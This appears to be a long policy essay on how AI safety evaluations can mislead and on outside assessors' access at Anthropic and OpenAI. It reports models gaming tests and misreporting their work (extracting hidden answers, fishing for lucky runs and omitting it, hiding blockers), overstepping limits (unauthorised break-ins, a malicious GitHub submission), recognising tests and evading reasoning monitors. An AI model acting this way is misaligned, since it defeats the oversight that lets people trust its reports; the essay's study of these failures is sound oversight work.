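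These expensive pauses are evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put its schedule first, but they followed security failures that managers could hardly ignore. An evaluator who asks for three more days because of an ambiguous score has a much weaker case. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

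Around the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is the best evidence that bad results reach leadership and are acted on, even when the launch team cannot have wanted them. But a clear failure is the easiest kind of result to report, and outsiders don't hear about a doubtful result that an author decided not to pursue.

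### How a deadline can change an honest report

With less time, testers may run a test fewer times. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking puzzle on one attempt in ten. Ten attempts then give a 65% chance of at least one success. Across 40 such puzzles, a tester would expect to see about 26 solved with ten attempts each, but only about four with one attempt each. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts could draw opposite conclusions from them.

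A deadline can also leave an odd result unexplained. Dubois and colleagues took the time to read some of the runs and found that refusals explained their low hacking scores. A tester who had to finish that afternoon might have reported the same scores without investigating, especially since everyone hoped for low scores.

Or an author may settle a doubt through wording. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" is true whether the search lasted a day or a month. An author who is unsure whether a strange result matters can call it "inconclusive" or mention it in a footnote, and the report goes out on time without a false sentence in it.

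All three effects are inferred from how testing works. Robinson's complaint and Chen's remarks document the pace at OpenAI, and Dubois and colleagues document how a score can mislead until someone reads the log. None of these sources shows that an author at OpenAI or Anthropic skipped a rerun or softened a sentence because of a launch.

OpenAI has a rule for training runs and evaluations that prevents staff from leaving an anomaly unexplained to save time. When its monitoring software raises an alert, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The 2025 Preparedness Framework has no such rule for a Capabilities Report, so an author can send the report to the advisory group with an odd score still unexplained.

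## What do evaluation logs show that a summary can leave out?

An evaluation log shows how a model got its score. A summary can leave that out even if every sentence in it is accurate. To produce the score, someone has to decide which runs count, how to treat crashes and refusals, how many attempts the model gets, which version to test and who grades the answers. Whoever writes the summary then decides which odd behaviours to mention. Most of these choices are reasonable, but they can put the same model above or below an alarm level.

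### A worked example: 30% or 40%

Suppose a developer decides that a success rate of 35% on a hacking test would raise an alarm, then runs the test 100 times. The model succeeds in 30 runs, so the summary report gives a success rate of 30%, below the alarm level.

The logs show that in 25 of the 70 failed runs, the tool that carried out the model's commands crashed before the model could finish. Those runs are poor evidence of what the model can do. Without them, the model succeeded in 30 of 75 runs, or 40%, which is above the alarm level.

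| How the crashed runs count | Successes | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Not at all | 30 | 75 | 40% |
| As successes (the worst case) | 55 | 100 | 55% |

An author can truthfully report only that the model succeeded in 30% of all runs, or only that it succeeded in 40% of the runs in which its tools worked. A careful author would give both figures and the number of crashes.

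The higher figure may be wrong, depending on why the tool crashed. If the tool crashed more often on the hardest puzzles, the model would probably have failed many of those runs anyway, and 40% is too high. If the model caused the crashes by giving the tool absurd commands, they are real failures and 30% is fair. The log can help settle this because it includes the commands the model gave just before each crash. Fixing the tool and repeating the 25 runs would be better still.

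The small number of runs also leaves a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way on the 30% and about 11 on the 40%, so neither figure is firm evidence that the model is above or below 35%.

### Crashes, refusals and cheating

Real evaluations have the same problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which reading the logs changed the meaning of a score. The researchers read hundreds of public logs and compared their findings with reports from testing organisations. In some of the evaluations they cite, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Several of the researchers work for organisations that make log-reading software, and people are more likely to publish a surprising log than a dull one, so the collection is better evidence of what can go wrong than of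 how often it does.

Logs sometimes show that a model failed tasks because of an easily fixed problem in the test setup. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes Docent, software that uses a language model to search logs for problems. On a benchmark called InterCode, Docent found that OpenAI's GPT-4o kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed in the test environment. Once the researchers added the packages, the share of tasks it solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. If the threshold for raising an alarm had been 75%, the same model would have crossed it only after the fix.

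Refusals can distort a score even more. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 logs of nine models from two unnamed developers. Each model attempted each of 71 hacking puzzles ten times. The main score was the share of puzzles a model solved at least once, and it rose steadily with newer models. The researchers read a sample of the failed runs, counted the messages and tool calls, and used keyword searches and a language model to look for particular behaviour.

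About 30% of one model's logs were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and the model typically sent them through the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve puzzles it hadn't tried.

Other models stopped using their tools after a first attempt and declared the puzzle impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long farewells. UK AISI calls this a soft refusal. It is harder to interpret than an apology because the model may have reached its limit or may only need a better prompt. The researchers showed that some scores were unreliable, but they couldn't correct them because they hadn't established which problems a different prompt or set-up would fix.

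A single pass rate can't measure both what criminals could do with a stolen model and what an ordinary user can get from the released product, because refusals should be counted differently in each case. Thieves could train the model to stop refusing, so a refusal hides what the model could do for them. For an ordinary user, a refusal means that the safeguard worked.

Cheating makes successes even harder to count. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A tester could count such a run as a success or a failure, or leave it out, and METR reported that its result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. METR said this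 in a public summary, so a summary can convey the problem if its author chooses to include it.

### Attempts, graders and model versions

UK AISI counts a puzzle as solved if a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which makes sense when one success is enough to show a dangerous ability. A company that wants an agent to answer customers needs a model that succeeds every time. These two standards can give very different figures for the same log. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at every task would solve 97% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 3% of them in all five.

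The settings for each attempt also matter. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents kept improving as testers let them use ten or a hundred times as many tokens. A setting may have less effect than the tester thinks. UK AISI set the level of reasoning to "high" for every model that could reason before answering, but the logs showed that two models from one developer hardly reasoned.

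Kirgis and colleagues used the five-out-of-five rule to reanalyse τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer while following a written company policy. Thirteen agents had passed an average of 20.8% of the tasks five times out of five. The researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which the stronger agents did worse. They gave language models the logs without the official result and asked whether the agent's answer should have passed. Then they checked each task by hand.

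Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The average score on the 25 sound tasks was 40.0%.

Removing tasks that almost every agent fails always raises the average, so the doubling proves little by itself. The two averages imply that the agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts. The specific faults are better evidence, and another team had already found many of them independently.

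Graders make mistakes on sound tasks too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led testers to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. They also cite CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, where the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers and testers underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. A reader needs to see the model's answer as well as its score to find such a mistake.

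Better tests could prevent many of these faults. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but they argue that as tasks get longer, even careful designers won't foresee every way an agent might pass or fail.

A summary also has to make clear which version of the model the testers used. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions before OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The versions had the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, asked each version for help evading screening. An early version without the separate filters that surround the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

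A report on the product could truthfully have given a refusal rate of 100% from the start. A reader would not have learned that the model itself rarely refused and that the filters around it apparently provided the protection. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access, early enough for OpenAI to change the model before launch.

### What a model did on the way to its answer

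Evaluation logs can show bad behaviour behind a correct answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a tool called Docent to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Many agents had taken shortcuts, such as finding the benchmark's answers on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the problem. Some did things that would be disastrous in a real product, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card.

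Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut that worked in the test may not exist. They are answering the objection that a win by shortcut should still count, since finding the shortcut takes ability too. The shortcut also matters to a safety reviewer, because a model that gets round the rules of a test may get round other rules.

Two models with the same score can also fail in different ways. In the reanalysis of τ-Bench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same. But in 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

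A model's recognition that it is being tested may be the most awkward behaviour to summarise. According to the AI news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned this in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests did not "provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Without that warning, the low rates would have looked reassuring.

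OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", the company's term for written reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limitations. It now says that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the findings on test awareness into account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the main findings from the next model's system card, which include more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, a better ability to evade software that monitors the model's reasoning.

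Logs have limits too, because they contain only what a model writes down. Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so it may recognise tests even more often than its logs suggest, as Transformer points out. A log also may not show whether a model memorised the answers during training. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI was concerned that the training data had contaminated the result and built a new internal version of the test.

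### Summaries written by AI

Anthropic has warned that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows how a model's report can mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave 3,000 hours of AI chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and told them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

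Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the gain was only 15% of the human technique's.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression than the logs. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look good. The logs show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

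Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but they had to check every result themselves. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human paper in training. Its write-up did not mention the paper's technique, SDPO, although Astra had searched the code it was given for "SDPO".

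Epoch tried only a few models on one research problem, and each model was describing its own work. A model that summarises somebody else's test may be less likely to overstate the result. But leaving out the number of repeats would matter in a safety report too.

OpenAI found a related fault in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section on "blocker deception". A crashed tool is also an obstacle, so if a model with this habit wrote up the 100 hacking runs, it might well report the 30% and leave out the crashes, even without a launch date to meet.

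### Why reviewers need summaries too

Nobody can read all the logs. Many of UK AISI's 6,390 logs ran to more than 10,000 words. If only half were that long, that half would total about 32 million words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need a full working year to read them. The runs behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* contain over 2.5 billion tokens.

Testers therefore also use AI to read logs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it infeasible to check every log for cheating by hand, so it had language models score them. The models worked from a list of known tricks for each benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count, and a category for anything else.

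These AI readers can be wrong, so someone has to check their labels. UK AISI assumed its language model's labels were accurate when it drew its charts, but acknowledged that it would be better to validate them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a research survey, lists the validity of conclusions drawn from logs among the open problems. Kirgis and colleagues argue, however, that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a competent reader. They recommend testing its labels against human judgements on logs not used to develop its instructions. They also think that reading a few logs closely is often worth more than spending the same money on extra test runs.

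People can misread logs too. A model that opens a file containing the answer may be cheating, or its instructions may have allowed it to look, and a reader who sees only that moment can't tell. Readers also need numbers, because if nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it didn't inflate the score much. A director who reads three alarming logs could come away with a less accurate picture of the model than one who reads a good table. Somebody who wanted to stop a launch could choose logs as selectively as somebody who wanted to hurry it.

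Some logs are also dangerous to share. The log of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack, and the log of a biological test may contain advice useful to a terrorist. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object to releasing logs because of trade secrets, privacy and contamination, in which published test material ends up in the training data of later models. They suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access. These are good reasons not to publish logs, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a company's own review body, which already handles sensitive matters.

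A serious incident may call for both methods. During one evaluation, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project on GitHub. UK AISI stopped all the evaluation runs within an hour of the first alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading to find out whether anything similar had happened in other runs.

Software is starting to connect summaries to the logs behind them. Transluce's *Docent Agent* produces reports that cite every run supporting each claim, so a reviewer who doubts a claim can open the runs behind it. In October 2026, UK AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the log.

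But the citations lead only to evidence for what the author chose to write. A report on the 100 hacking runs could cite all 30 successes correctly and never mention a crash. A reviewer would have to open the logs of some of the 70 failed runs to find the crashes.

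## What have outside assessors been allowed to see, and what did they find?

Outside assessors have usually seen either a finished model or a report that the company wrote about it. In 2026 a few also began working with internal records, mainly at Anthropic. They generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but they thought its evidence was too thin to justify confidence in that conclusion, and the private version of its report worried them more than the public one would have. No outsider appears to have published a comparison of an internal safety report with the logs behind it, which would be the most direct test of whether such reports are complete.

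### Four kinds of access

An outside assessor can check different things depending on whether a company provides the model to test, its own report to read, examples it has picked, or the logs.

| What the outsider gets | What the outsider can check | What the outsider still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How it behaves in the outsider's own tests | What the company's tests found |
| The company's report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in it | Results that the authors left out |
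| Examples the company picked | Whether the report describes those cases fairly | How typical they are |
| The logs | Which runs the report missed or misread | Runs that the company didn't record or hand over |

Most outside testing has covered only the model, often only the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while only employees are using a model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and a tester can't learn about those by questioning the model.

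### What four companies showed METR

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning text. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four.

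The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that it hadn't noted the redaction of some interesting supporting details.

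METR acknowledged that, because it needs good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. The absence of a criticism from the public report is therefore only weak evidence that METR had none.

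### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

Anthropic has standing terms for outside review of its Risk Reports. The company picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic particularly wants people who know how such tests can mislead. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

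Outside reviewers get a private version of the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic removes only what it must for legal reasons, and says it won't cut something merely because it is sensitive. It may divide the report among specialists as long as every section goes to at least one of them. It asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days and expects to spend some time answering their questions. The chief executive has usually approved the report before reviewers start, so their comments are more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's own.

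The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and identify where they disagree with it. They also judge the redactions, including whether anything hidden from the public bears on those disagreements. They must not disclose confidential information, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

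These terms are generous for reading a report, but they don't include access to the logs. A reviewer can object that a section has too little evidence, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to supply more. The policy also requires a full review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. Otherwise, a review happens if Anthropic wants one or the trust asks for it.

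METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before the current version of the policy took effect. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other materials. It wrote one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a version it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was less favourable. After seeing additional non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low.

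### METR's October review

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR examined that claim in a review published on 20 October.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, as outlined in its contents list, that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. It also argues that the expected harm from their known misalignment was low, and that they were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If a model did misbehave, the report argues, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. The section containing this argument also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

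METR's reviewers had only the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report to work from. For that reason, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave.

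This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because an argument based on what models can't yet do gets weaker as models improve, while good safeguards might keep working. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal report contained some examples that the public version did not. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring, a safeguard central to the company's case, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

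The same examples count in favour of Anthropic's internal reporting, because they show that its staff included at least some evidence of weak monitoring in the document that went to the chief executive. But METR could not tell whether the examples were typical, or whether the logs contained worse ones, because it saw only the examples that Anthropic's staff had selected.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, so METR had less freedom than formal reviewers should have under the policy. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions. The reviewers took on the work before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

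### A break-in that the first search missed

A search of logs provides the best evidence that a company's account can be incomplete. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. Anthropic found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet.

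Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and staff noticed them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When they scanned the missing set, they found an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

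Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident because they were preparing records for METR. The July account was incomplete because staff had searched the wrong set of records, which could have happened without any dishonesty. An outsider who asks for "all the logs" runs the same risk, because the company decides which files that means. The second search was far larger, but it relied on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models, so it could have missed a kind of misbehaviour that Claude tends to overlook.

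### Anthropic's pledge and its first results

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and the resulting models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its competitors. Gyges (2026) quotes the essay in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

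On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The six also got company computers and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The first large study based on extensive access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later, although METR had begun the work in August, before the pledge. It estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on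 test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Both figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

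Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might read that evidence differently, but only METR and Anthropic can see it.

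Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but made no cuts to it. It cut the November study heavily, probably because that study drew on commercial secrets, while the review was mainly about the quality of an argument.

METR also compared how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than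 two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt. Even a small doubt mattered because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling in the rate of progress that automation can plausibly explain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Crossing the policy's main threshold for automated research can also make an outside review compulsory, so Anthropic's own reading of a number very close to two helps determine whether it must allow one.

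### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether the evidence held up and whether staff had kept to the conditions. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

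The first agreements came on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Length and staff | Question | Records it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Do models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
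| METR | Not announced | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of saved models, training and test logs, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch lying, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, selected tests, many past logs and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Not announced | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Model internals |

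Much of this comes from OpenAI's own descriptions, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, including looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring missed. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

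Transluce's assignment comes closest to a direct check on a company's evaluations, because its staff can compare the tests with logs of what the models did. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks, but it doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI also screens each assessor for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before approving them. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

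Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although it will test at least one. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the models furthest from release, where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise.

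If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings in any case, so it will have an account of OpenAI's tests that the company's executives did not write or edit.

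The terms for Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) are similar in some ways. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect what readers can judge.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Assessors can still use a tip to decide where to look, and they may then find something in the logs that they can publish.

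### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviewing employees was important because they "help you find your blind spots".

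Apollo's assessors can talk to OpenAI employees on a list that OpenAI approves in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who noticed that a report left out a bad result could hardly tell the assessors in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

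In October, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three said that OpenAI was still developing its rules on dealing with outsiders during that investigation, and that they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs. They also said their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

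The letter gives only the researchers' side of the dispute, but their concern about assessors doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals. If employees don't know what they may tell an outsider, many will say nothing. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to publish clear rules and to keep Altman's promise. They feared the company would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside assessors much narrower access. OpenAI kept METR but gave assessors less access than Altman had promised.

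Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to commission, and that the programme plausibly meets the company's commitments under a separate White House accord. But he says it clearly doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which the company's announcement didn't mention.

Gyges objects to the whole approach, and argued against METR's role at Anthropic before either programme had started. He thinks METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and isn't independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. The dismissed researchers' careers also show how small the field is. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang came to OpenAI from UK AISI.

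This is a fair objection to calling the arrangement supervision, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. It applies less to what METR has published so far. METR told readers that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than it looked and that the company had withheld most of the key evidence, and an assessor anxious to please would probably have worded those findings more gently.

### Why the assessors accepted

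The assessors knew about these limits when they signed. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing needed access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, it accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access". It considers the right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the deal.

Outside assessors at an AI company have no analysis plan to check the results against, as they would in a clinical trial, so they can't use one to spot missing results. But if they can publish a list of the requests the company refused, readers at least learn where the gaps are. The company may also prefer granting a reasonable request to having its refusal published.

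Transluce describes its six-week pilot as a first step. It and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Before it had a deal, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

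The assessors are also betting that partial access now will lead to more later. METR's history with Anthropic gives them some reason for hope. Early in 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's written reports, and by October six of its staff had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. But both companies granted this access voluntarily, and the assessors at OpenAI have not yet published any findings that might make the company less willing to continue it.

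## Which parts of the clinical-trial arrangement carry over to AI evaluation?

The separate route from the data to the judges carries over well. Keeping results secret from the sponsor carries over badly, because an AI developer has to see its model's failures to fix them. Most objections to the comparison are objections to secrecy. But some also apply to the separate route, which would be harder to build because few people can read the logs well, releases come quickly, and some logs are dangerous to share.

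### Who would play each part

| Clinical trial | AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | A developer can change its model after every test, while a sponsor usually tests a fixed drug |
| Trial team | Launch team, and the staff who run the tests | A trial team works without knowing the interim results, but AI staff see them as they come in |
| Statistical data analysis centre | No settled counterpart | The developer's own staff usually write the report |
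| Data monitoring committee | Review body | Its members usually work for the developer, and some of them also make the final decision |
| Regulator | Regulator | FDA must approve a new drug before it goes on sale, but no US agency has to approve a new AI model |

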